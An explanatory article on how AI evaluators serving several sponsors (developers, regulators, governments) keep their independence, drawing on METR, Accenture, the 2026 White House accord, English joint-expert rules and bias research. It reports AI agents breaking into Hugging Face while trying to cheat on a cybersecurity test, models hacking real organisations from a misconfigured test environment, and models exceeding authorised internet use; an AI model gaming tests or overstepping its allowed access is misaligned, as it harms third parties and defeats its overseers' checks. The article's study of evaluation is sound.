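# Independence of AI evaluators who answer to several sponsors

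## What it means for an AI evaluator to answer to several sponsors

An AI evaluator is a person, panel or organisation that tests an AI system, or examines how its developer works, and reports the findings. Evaluators include government institutes, consulting firms and nonprofits such as METR in California. They mostly evaluate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

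Some evaluators deal with more than one party. Two rival companies may open their records to the same team. A company may pay for an assessment that a regulator is waiting to read, or governments that distrust each other may back a single panel. The parties often hope for different answers, so the evaluator has to reach and publish a finding that at least one of them may dislike.

### What evaluators do and why outsiders depend on them

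The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, divides outside assessment into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In a confirmatory assessment, the evaluator checks the developer's own work. It may re-run the tests, check whether they measure what they are meant to, or examine the argument from the results to a claim of safety. Re-running everything is expensive, so evaluators usually pick the results that matter most, such as a score just below the threshold at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. In a robustness assessment, evaluators use their own methods, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards. In a supplementary assessment, the evaluator lends the developer expertise or extra staff, and an evaluator who does only that is more like a contractor than an independent reviewer.

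The Forum adds that developers engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. In practice, the developer chooses both the timing and the depth. OpenAI, for instance, writes that since GPT-4 it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, versions of a model saved before its release. For GPT-5 it coordinated outside tests in areas including deception, offensive hacking and planning biology lab work.

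Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) records a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The basic case for outside evaluators is that they end this self-grading. But they still depend on the developer for access to the models, the logs of what the models did, and the staff who can explain the logs.

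The developer also cannot publish all of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see the material and pass on evidence and reasoned conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released in November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Anthropic left METR free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure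 how to combine it. In a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, given the stakes.

Lack of time adds to the problem. In July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

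### Sponsors and what they do

A sponsor is a party that appoints an evaluator, pays it, gives it evidence or formally receives its report. In everyday speech, the word usually means only the party that pays. The wider definition is more useful here because each role gives a party a different way to influence the result. A party that appoints the evaluator can choose a sympathetic team, and one that pays can decline to renew the contract. A company that holds the evidence can withhold some of it. A party that receives the report may be able to delay it or ask for changes.

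These roles often fall to different parties:

- **Appointing.** When OpenAI took on four outside assessors in November 2026, it kept the right in many cases to approve each member of their teams, as Mother Jones reports. METR was one of the four, and METR takes no money from AI companies. So a company can have a hand in choosing the people without paying them.
- **Paying.** Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation. For METR's part in the same effort, the two organisations discussed an arrangement in which METR would use its own funds, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.
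- **Supplying evidence.** In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had given early versions of its o3 model to the US and UK AI Safety Institutes. Those institutes belong to governments. OpenAI supplied what they tested, but it was not their employer.
- **Receiving the report.** METR tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, yet Anthropic could review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* drew attention to that term.

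Funding alone is therefore a poor test of an evaluator's independence. In the Opus 5.5 case, Anthropic did not pay but still influenced the wording.

### Three arrangements, one of them a joint commission

In a joint commission, two or more sponsors appoint one evaluator together or are all entitled to the evaluator's report. Several arrangements resemble this, but only some meet the definition.

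The simplest case is one evaluator shared by parties with opposed interests, such as two rival companies, a company and its regulator, or two governments. If they choose the evaluator together, or each has a right to the report, this is a joint commission in the strict sense. AI has few examples. The nearest is probably the International AI Safety Report, which experts write for many governments. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. That would not be a joint commission, because each laboratory would be judging a competitor and they would have no common evaluator.

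In other arrangements, a company pays the evaluator and a regulator or the public reads the result, roughly as in financial audit. Whether this counts as a joint commission depends on the reader's rights. A regulator is a second sponsor if it helps choose the evaluator or has a formal right to the report alongside the company. Members of the public who only read a published report are not sponsors, because they had no part in the appointment and have no right to demand anything. State audit laws meet the strict definition where they give a public authority a formal right to the report. Based on what the two companies have announced, Accenture's work at Anthropic does not meet it, because no outside body shares in the appointment, although Anthropic expects evaluators to inform the public.

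An evaluator may also work for several rival companies under separate agreements. The fullest example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a single public report after each company had decided which of its own non-public information METR could disclose. The companies were given notice of the public report, with a draft, one week before publication, but none had a right to approve it, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

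The companies did not appoint METR together, and none had a right to another's private report, so this was not a joint commission. The pressures were still similar. Any company could leave silently before it approved the release of its information, so readers would not have known if a fifth had begun the exercise and left. METR also writes that it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This favours no single company, but it means the public did not get a comparison that an evaluator with access to four rivals is unusually well placed to offer.

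Accenture may end up in the same position. Its agreement with Anthropic is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* notes that, according to Anthropic, Accenture will work with other AI developers in similar capacities. Accenture also advertises that Faculty, the AI firm it acquired, has already tested models for some of the leading laboratories.

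### Independence in fact and in appearance

Independence is an evaluator's freedom to reach and publish the finding its evidence supports, no matter which sponsor that displeases. An evaluator can be free to do one without the other. It may need permission to publish a finding it reached freely, or it may talk itself out of an awkward conclusion even though it has every right to publish it.

Independence in fact concerns what the evaluator does with an unwelcome result, while independence in appearance concerns whether an informed outsider, who cannot watch this happen, has good reason to trust it. METR shows how much the two can differ. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Curi adds that one of the lead outside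 investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is the spouse of Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. People in the field also point out that AI research is a small field and that former laboratory staff are well suited to the work.

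None of these ties shows that METR softened a finding. METR gives better evidence on that point in the *Frontier Risk Report*, where it writes that its work relies on good working relationships with companies and that this affected both the pilot's design and smaller judgement calls. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good editing. But the pressure it describes came from its need for access, so a rule against taking company money would not have removed it.

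The doubt about Accenture is commercial. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the firm, and training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff, nine months before choosing Accenture as an evaluator. These ties give outsiders a reason to discount a favourable report, though they don't prove that Accenture will go easy on Anthropic. On the day Anthropic announced the choice, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these conditions, evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier developers, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business.

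### The pledges and the accord of September 2026

Until 2026, most outside evaluators worked from outside the developer and tested a model shortly before release. On 12 September that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let independent evaluators work within the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access. In this arrangement, called an embedded assessment, outside staff work inside a developer with some of the access its employees have. They can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people who make them.

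Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic also acknowledged in the announcement that there were no standards for what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and no settled system for funding them. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

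The White House accord followed on 29 September. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company agrees to run internal controls on its models, empower an internal team to check those controls, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls operate as intended. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal.

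The reporting line in the accord therefore ends inside the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so six companies may engage six auditors, each applying different tests for a different board. Two companies could still choose the same auditor, although the four commitments don't create a joint commission. The accord is also weaker on access than the September pledges, since it doesn't call for employee-level access.

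Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the team had six people and that Anthropic had no veto over publication of the risk analysis. Even without a veto, a company can keep a lot from readers, as the heavy redactions in METR's November report show.

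OpenAI announced its version on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in a pilot, each on its own terms. AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, a claim he found plausible, and did not mention Altman's pledge. A company can apparently satisfy the accord while showing its evaluators much less than an employee would see.

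CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. The word "hire" suggests that each company will appoint and pay its own auditor. The milestones CNA lists do not cover how much the auditor may see, or whether anyone beyond the board will read the report. In September the signatories had written that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law as the technology evolves. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* notes that by early December Amodei had gone further, with a second essay that sets out five things AI legislation should include.

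## Deciding between one joint evaluator and several separate ones

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed that each would hire auditors separately. Sponsors who want the same question answered can share one evaluator, or each can hire its own. They can also jointly commission two or more evaluators to examine the question and report separately, with every sponsor entitled to see every report.

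Sharing one evaluator takes the least work. The developer has to arrange access, brief its staff and negotiate redactions only once, and the sponsors don't argue about whose tests were better. A shared evaluator suits questions that need a single answer, such as whether a model has crossed the threshold at which stronger safeguards are required. But no second team checks the work, so one mistake can reach every sponsor.

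With one evaluator per sponsor, each party gets an expert it trusts, who will pursue the questions it cares about. A regulator's evaluator may look in places where the company's evaluator had no reason to. But each evaluator depends on a single sponsor, so readers should expect each report to favor its sponsor, and someone has to choose between the reports when they conflict.

Several evaluators who report separately to all the sponsors cost the most, but their agreement counts as evidence, provided they study the same question by different methods. Hiring several firms doesn't guarantee this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's four assessors each have a different task, so one assessor's report will seldom confirm or contradict another's.

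### The single joint expert in English civil courts

English civil courts face a similar choice whenever two litigants want expert evidence on the same issue. Under *Part 35* of the Ministry of Justice's Civil Procedure Rules, the court may direct that a single joint expert give the evidence. This expert prepares one report for the court on behalf of two or more of the parties. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) gives the practical details.

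Both sides instruct the expert and should try to agree on joint instructions, including which documents the expert will see and which assumptions the expert should make. If they can't agree, each side may send its own instructions, with a copy to the other, and should make clear where they disagree. If a party sends no instructions, the expert can set a deadline, normally with at least seven days' notice, and then start without them, as long as the expert notes in the report that they were missing.

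Both sides are also jointly and severally liable for the fee unless the court orders otherwise, so the expert can recover the whole amount from either of them. The court can cap the fee and order the parties to pay it into court before the expert starts. Once the money is in court, neither side has much chance to punish an unwelcome report by withholding payment.

If the two sides give a joint expert conflicting instructions, the expert still writes a single report. When they want the expert to assume different facts, the report may give a separate opinion for each assumption, and the court decides which facts are true. An AI evaluator could do the same. If a developer and a regulator disagree about whether a monitoring system will stay in place after a model's release, the evaluator can report the risk both with and without the system.

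Under the guidance, a joint expert should also not attend a meeting with only one side unless all the parties have agreed in writing or the court has directed it. The expert should send the report to everyone at the same time. A useful test of independence in the guidance is whether the expert would express the same opinion if another party had given the same instructions.

Joint experts are the norm in lower-value claims. In other cases, the court weighs factors listed in the Ministry of Justice's practice direction accompanying the rules. Separate experts are easier to justify when more money is in dispute or the issue is more important or complex. The court also considers whether the field is well established or experts are likely to hold a range of opinions, and whether a claim to legal privilege (the right to keep certain communications confidential) makes a joint expert inappropriate.

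Litigation Letter's *Joint Single Experts* summarises *Peet v Mid-Kent Health Care Trust*, a Court of Appeal decision on when to use a joint expert. The court treated a joint expert as the normal choice for non-medical evidence unless there were special circumstances. It accepted that medical evidence could be harder to restrict, because it could raise difficult issues about the right form and standard of treatment. A party can still hire its own adviser when there is a joint expert, but it cannot recover the cost from the other side.

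By these criteria, a joint evaluator suits the question of whether a model reached a computer outside its test environment, because the answer is largely a matter of record and one evaluator could establish it for everyone. Whether a model would hide its aims from its developer is closer to the disputed medical questions in *Peet*, because the methods are new and competent people disagree about what the results mean. Sponsors therefore have good reason to want more than one opinion on it.

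The English system also relies on the authority of a court, which AI sponsors usually lack. The expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays the expert. The court can choose the expert if the parties cannot agree, and it can direct separately appointed experts to discuss their differences. Two companies that share an AI evaluator would have to create an equivalent authority in their agreement.

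### How a second sponsor changes the incentives

Economists call it common agency when several parties (the principals) try to influence the same agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models principals who do this simultaneously and without coordinating. Their combined rewards always bring about the agent's action at the lowest possible cost, but the action itself may be inefficient. It is efficient if and only if the principals, by colluding, could have secured the best action at the cost they would pay if they could observe everything the agent did.

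That condition is demanding for evaluators, because sponsors rarely know how hard an evaluator looked for a problem or which awkward records it chose not to follow up. Efficiency in the model also concerns only the principals and the agent, not whether a finding is true or whether the public benefits. So the theory gives no general assurance that competing sponsors will push an evaluator towards the truth.

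The rewards can also come much later. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in their work on menu auctions, mention a regulator who retires from government into a lucrative job in the industry. For an evaluator, the delayed reward is often the next contract.

Suppose an evaluator must report that a model is either safe or unsafe. Future fees are worth 60 from sponsor A and 40 from sponsor B, and each sponsor will renew its contract only if it gets the finding it wants. If A wants "safe" and B wants "unsafe", the evaluator keeps 60 by reporting "safe" and 40 by reporting "unsafe", so its net financial incentive to report "safe" is 20. If both want "safe", it keeps 100 by reporting "safe" and nothing otherwise, so the incentive is 100.

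The table adds some other cases for comparison.

| Future fees | What the sponsors want | Net pull on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| A 60, no second sponsor | A wants "safe" | 60 towards "safe" |
| A 60, B 40 | Opposite findings | 20 towards "safe" |
| A 60, B 40 | Both want "safe" | 100 towards "safe" |
| A 60, B 5 | Opposite findings | 55 towards "safe" |
| A 60, B 130 | Opposite findings | 70 towards "unsafe" |

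A second sponsor therefore protects independence only if its interest is opposed to A's and its weight is comparable. A very small opposing sponsor hardly matters, and a very large one replaces A's influence with its own. Once B's fees are more than twice A's, the evaluator is under more pressure than it was with A alone.

Few sponsors disagree about everything. Suppose A pays fees *a*, B pays smaller fees *b*, and the two want opposite results on a share *q* of the findings and the same result on the rest. The average pull is then *q*(*a* − *b*) + (1 − *q*)(*a* + *b*) = *a* + *b*(1 − 2*q*). With fees of 60 and 40, this is 100 − 80*q*, compared with 60 from A alone. Adding B therefore reduces the average pull only if the two sponsors disagree on more than half of the findings.

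Rival AI companies compete for customers, so they want different answers about whose model is safer. But they may well want the same answer about whether current testing methods are good enough, or whether the industry needs stricter rules. On those questions, a second developer adds to the pressure from the first. In its pilot study of four developers, METR chose not to emphasise comparisons between companies, which is where their interests are opposed.

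Sharing an agent can help rivals act together. In *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion*, Bernheim and Whinston (1985) modelled competing firms that independently hand some of their marketing to common agents. The firms can end up charging the prices a cartel would choose. The comparison is loose because an evaluator doesn't set prices, but an evaluator paid by several developers will learn what each will tolerate and may settle on a standard that suits them all.

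The calculation counts only fees, so it would show no pressure on an evaluator like METR, which takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access. It also leaves out evaluators' professional conscience and their reputation among readers who are not sponsors, both of which can matter more to them than the next contract. Nor does it account for the possibility that sponsors may be bluffing when they threaten to leave, or may bargain with each other over which findings to contest.

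A small net pull doesn't guarantee an accurate report either. If sponsors A and B are each worth 50 to the evaluator and want opposite findings, the net pull is zero, but the evaluator loses 50 whichever finding it reaches. Its safest choice may be a report so vague that neither sponsor has a reason to leave.

### One contractor and four developers

Even an evaluator under no pressure can be wrong, and when several developers use the same evaluator, they can all inherit the same error. This happened in 2026 with Irregular, an Israeli company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Its clients included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had hired it separately rather than jointly.

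Irregular asked models to break into fictional companies inside a test environment that should have had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. Models from all four developers broke into the systems of real organisations, in several cases because a fictional company had the same name as a real one.

Anthropic discovered the problem. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began checking its old tests on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It went through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

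The other disclosures took longer:

- **OpenAI.** Irregular notified the company on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) published an account on 4 August.
- **Meta.** The company confirmed an incident on 5 August, and Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, reported its statement.
- **Google.** The company confirmed three break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* adds that, according to Irregular, all the breaches were part of one issue and it had told the developers concerned in late July.

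Google had therefore known about the break-ins for about seven weeks. Its reasons for not disclosing them earlier were that its model, Gemini, had done no damage and had stopped as soon as it recognised the mistake, according to Origo's Hungarian report *Elszabadult a Google mesterséges intelligenciája, három valódi céget is feltört* (2026).

On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company had declined to say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular later said that it had already told Google by then. It may have felt bound by client confidentiality, a normal duty for a contractor. As a result, the public learned of the problem one client at a time, while the evaluator knew its full extent. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that a single misconfigured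 test environment is a story about managing a supplier, whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would be a story about what AI can do.

The parties also disagreed about who was to blame. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic first described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it was approaching the fixes as if it were responsible. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration in a third party's environment. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed.

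Outside experts were harder on the developers. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many people in cybersecurity would see Anthropic's lapse as "sloppy" (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). He said a mainstream security company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and possibly regulatory action.

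The disclosures are about whether Irregular kept the models contained, and they don't show that its test scores were wrong. But the same kind of flaw could affect a score, and then four developers could publish matching results that were all wrong for the same reason. Suppose two evaluators each have a 1 in 10 chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 1 time in 100. If half of each evaluator's misses come from a fault in a tool they share, both will miss it about 1 time in 19, so the second evaluator adds much less assurance.

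Another evaluator, the UK government's AI Security Institute, failed in a different way that summer. It had deliberately given models internet access without explaining how they were allowed to use it, and in some runs the models went beyond what the institute had authorised. Its monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, three days after the tests began, whereas Irregular's problem had gone unnoticed since at least April. Separate evaluators can still make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same mistake.

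Sharing Irregular did have one advantage. Two days after Anthropic reported the problem, Irregular told OpenAI about its own incident, which might have taken far longer to surface if each developer had used a different contractor. A joint commission could require the evaluator to tell every sponsor about a flaw at the same time, much as an English joint expert sends out a report. It could also set a deadline for telling the public.

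SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes another safeguard. If an evaluator finds months later that a test environment was faulty, it should be able to tell each client whether that client's tests ran in that environment. The evaluator would therefore need to record the configuration used for every test.

Using one reviewer to investigate several failures concentrates risk. Tom's Guide notes that METR, which had helped document the Hugging Face break-in, was also investigating Anthropic's incidents. METR can compare the two cases better than two separate reviewers could, but any blind spot in its approach will affect both investigations.

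### Rivals that test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their results in August. Because each company used its own tests, a fault in one set would not have affected the results of the other, whereas a fault in a shared contractor's tests could have affected both.

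A competitor also has a commercial reason to find fault, which offsets the developer's wish to look good. But each company knew the other was writing about its models too, which gave both a reason to be polite.

Each company published both favorable and unfavorable findings about the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in many of its tests, but raised concerns about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some hallucination tests, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. The exercise covered only released models, and neither company could examine how the other monitored its unreleased ones.

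Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, which would extend this approach to rival states. The US government has asked for something more modest. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reports that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed interest in setting up a system with China for disclosing potentially serious AI incidents. Later that week, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China. Such a channel lets each government give its own account of an incident without having to accept a common evaluator's findings.

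The example with fees of 60 and 40 suggests that a common evaluator might work between governments that want opposite findings and have comparable power to reward or punish it. The American and Chinese governments are in that position if a model from one country breaks into the systems of a company in the other, because each wants a different finding about blame. But both might prefer a lenient inspection of their most capable models, and sharing an evaluator would then make matters worse.

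Secrecy also makes a joint evaluator harder to arrange. English courts may refuse a joint expert when a party has privileged material to protect, and governments have much more to hide from each other than most litigants. A joint inquiry into a single incident would be easier to arrange than joint testing of each country's models, because the evaluator would need to see only the records of that incident.

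## Appointing the evaluator and the members of a panel

Sponsors who agree on a joint evaluator or a panel still have to decide who will serve. If they want the evaluation to reach different conclusions, they will probably want different people. A good procedure therefore has to fill each position even when the sponsors disagree, without letting one of them choose alone.

### Five ways to choose

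Under joint agreement, the sponsors exchange names, each candidate discloses past dealings with all of them, and the sponsors appoint someone whom nobody opposes. Every sponsor has a veto, so none can impose its own candidate. But sponsors with a shared interest can still agree on someone lenient, and a veto helps whoever gains from delay. If a developer may release its model during the search, it can keep rejecting names without holding up the release. If it must wait for the report, the regulator can delay the release by rejecting names. A deadline after which somebody else chooses limits delay by either side. Vetoes can also be narrower. In many cases, OpenAI has the right to approve individual members of its assessors' teams, so it can turn away one researcher without objecting to the organisation.

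Two sponsors can each name one member of a panel, and the members or the sponsors then choose a chair. Arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute hire private judges instead of going to court, often works this way. If both members always side with whoever named them, the chair decides every disputed question, so the choice of chair matters most. Even then, those members may be useful, because each can explain one side's evidence and notice what the other side leaves out.

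This method becomes lopsided when there are more sponsors. If four developers and a regulator each name a member, the developers will have named four of the panel's six members, counting the chair. Whenever the developers want the same answer, their members can outvote the regulator's member and the chair together. Giving the developers one seat to share would prevent this.

In a third method, a neutral body sends every sponsor the same list of candidates. Each sponsor strikes the names it can't accept, ranks the rest and returns the list without seeing the others' answers. The neutral body adds up the ranks of each candidate that no sponsor struck and appoints the one with the lowest total.

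With unlimited strikes, any sponsor can empty the list, so the agreement needs a cap. If *m* sponsors have *s* strikes each, the list needs at least *ms* + 1 names to guarantee that one remains. With three strikes each, two sponsors need a list of 7 names and five sponsors need 16, which may be more than the number of qualified evaluators.

When sponsors choose an evaluator by striking names from a list, several of them can still bias the choice by coordinating their strikes. Suppose four developers and a regulator each have three strikes on a list of 16. The developers can remove the 12 names they like least, so the evaluator will be one of their four favorites, whatever the regulator strikes. The regulator has even less influence if it uses strikes on names the developers also strike. The agreement could instead give the developers three strikes to share. Whoever draws up the list also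 has a lot of power, because the sponsors can choose only from the names on it.

An appointing authority is a neutral body that selects the evaluator or the chair when the sponsors don't choose or can't agree. The sponsors name it in their original agreement, ideally before they know what they will disagree about. It receives the terms of reference, which set out the evaluator's question and powers. It then checks candidates for conflicts of interest, hears objections and appoints. A strict agreement lets a sponsor block the choice only by proving a conflict. Anyone who controls the authority's leadership or budget could still get sympathetic candidates appointed. English civil courts play this role for joint experts, but rival governments have no court above them and would need a body that both accept. The General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

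A licensing body can approve a pool of evaluators, remove anyone with a conflict of interest and choose one of the rest at random, much as researchers randomly assigned environmental auditors in an experiment in Gujarat, India. Random selection prevents anyone from picking a favoured evaluator directly, but someone could still fill the pool with favoured candidates.

Letting the developer refuse the evaluator it is assigned quickly weakens this protection. Suppose 3 of the 10 evaluators in a pool are lenient and the developer knows which ones. If it must accept the first draw, it has a 30% chance of getting a lenient evaluator. One refusal raises that chance to 53%, and two raise it to 71%, so refusals should require evidence of a conflict of interest. Random assignment may also pick someone without the right skills unless the body draws only from evaluators who can do the job, and for specialised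 work there may be only two or three.

### How far the appointing side shifts judgement

The choice of appointment method matters partly because even good professionals' findings can depend on who appointed them. Some of the clearest evidence comes from forensic psychology. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offender case files. They randomly assigned the experts to believe they were consulting for either the prosecution or the defence. Each expert scored each offender on two widely used risk-assessment instruments.

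The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect the study found was *d* = 0.85, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that an expert picked at random from the prosecution group would score an offender higher than one picked from the defence group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

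The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* puts the number of participants at 118 and describes them as experienced practitioners from several states. Murrie said he and his co-author were surprised by how easily they found the effect.

A sceptic could object that parties hire experts who already agree with them, so the prosecution's expert would have given the high score anyway. Something similar does happen, since experts also choose their clients. Neal, in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased Before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that their attitudes to capital punishment affected which side's referrals they were willing to accept in capital cases.

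It is hard to tell from records of past cases whether the appointment biased an evaluator or the party chose someone who already shared its views. In 2011 Albert Jan van den Berg, himself an arbitrator, published a count of dissents by arbitrators whom one party had appointed. A dissent in favor of that party could come from loyalty, but it could equally come from the views that led the party to choose that arbitrator. The Murrie experiment rules out the second explanation because experts were assigned to sides at random.

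Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, also used random assignment to get round this problem, this time with arbitration experts around the world. In a survey, they randomly assigned arbitrators to either an appointment by a party or a blind appointment, in which the arbitrator did not know which party had made it, according to *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (2016), a Kluwer Arbitration Blog post by one of the researchers. They found that professional arbitrators were predisposed to favor the party that appointed them. They call this an affiliation effect, and it can operate even when the arbitrator is trying to be neutral.

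Kluwer Arbitration Blog acknowledges that the experiment could not show how one member's bias changes a whole panel's decision. Equal and opposite biases might cancel out when two sponsors appoint one member each, but this is less likely on a six-member panel where developers appoint four.

Neither study involved AI evaluators, but there is some reason to expect them to be more prone to the effect. Research summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* suggests that experts may lean towards their own side more when the evidence has weaknesses, and many AI tests are new and disputed. Researchers could measure the effect in AI evaluators by giving two groups the same records of a model's behaviour, telling one group that the developer had appointed them and the other that a regulator had.

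Puig's *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* recommends hiding from appointees which party chose them, partly because this lets the parties keep their role in forming the panel. It removes an appointee's reason to be loyal to the party that chose them. A developer and a regulator could both approach their nominees through an intermediary, although in a field as small as AI evaluation a nominee might guess which sponsor had chosen them. Blind appointment does not stop a sponsor from nominating someone who already shares its views, so it would work better if the other sponsor had a limited right to strike names. Random assignment from a well-chosen pool addresses both loyalty and biased selection, because neither sponsor picks the evaluator.

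### What the state laws of 2026 leave to companies

American lawmakers have started to regulate who may evaluate AI, but they mostly do not choose the evaluator themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares eight laws and proposals, five of them enacted. Many of these use the term "independent verification organisation", or IVO, for a licensed expert body that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria.

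California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, sets up a process for designating IVOs. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or ending it. *SB 813* (2026), as published on GovBuddy, directs the agency to consider whether an IVO is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may accept payment from that company at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

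No company has to hire an IVO, and the agency does not assign one, so a company that wants an assessment can shop among the designated organisations. SB 813 also gives the state no right to the findings of each assessment. The annual reports that IVOs must send to the agency and the legislature cover their methods, governance and funding. The industry also has a say in the criteria, because the agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

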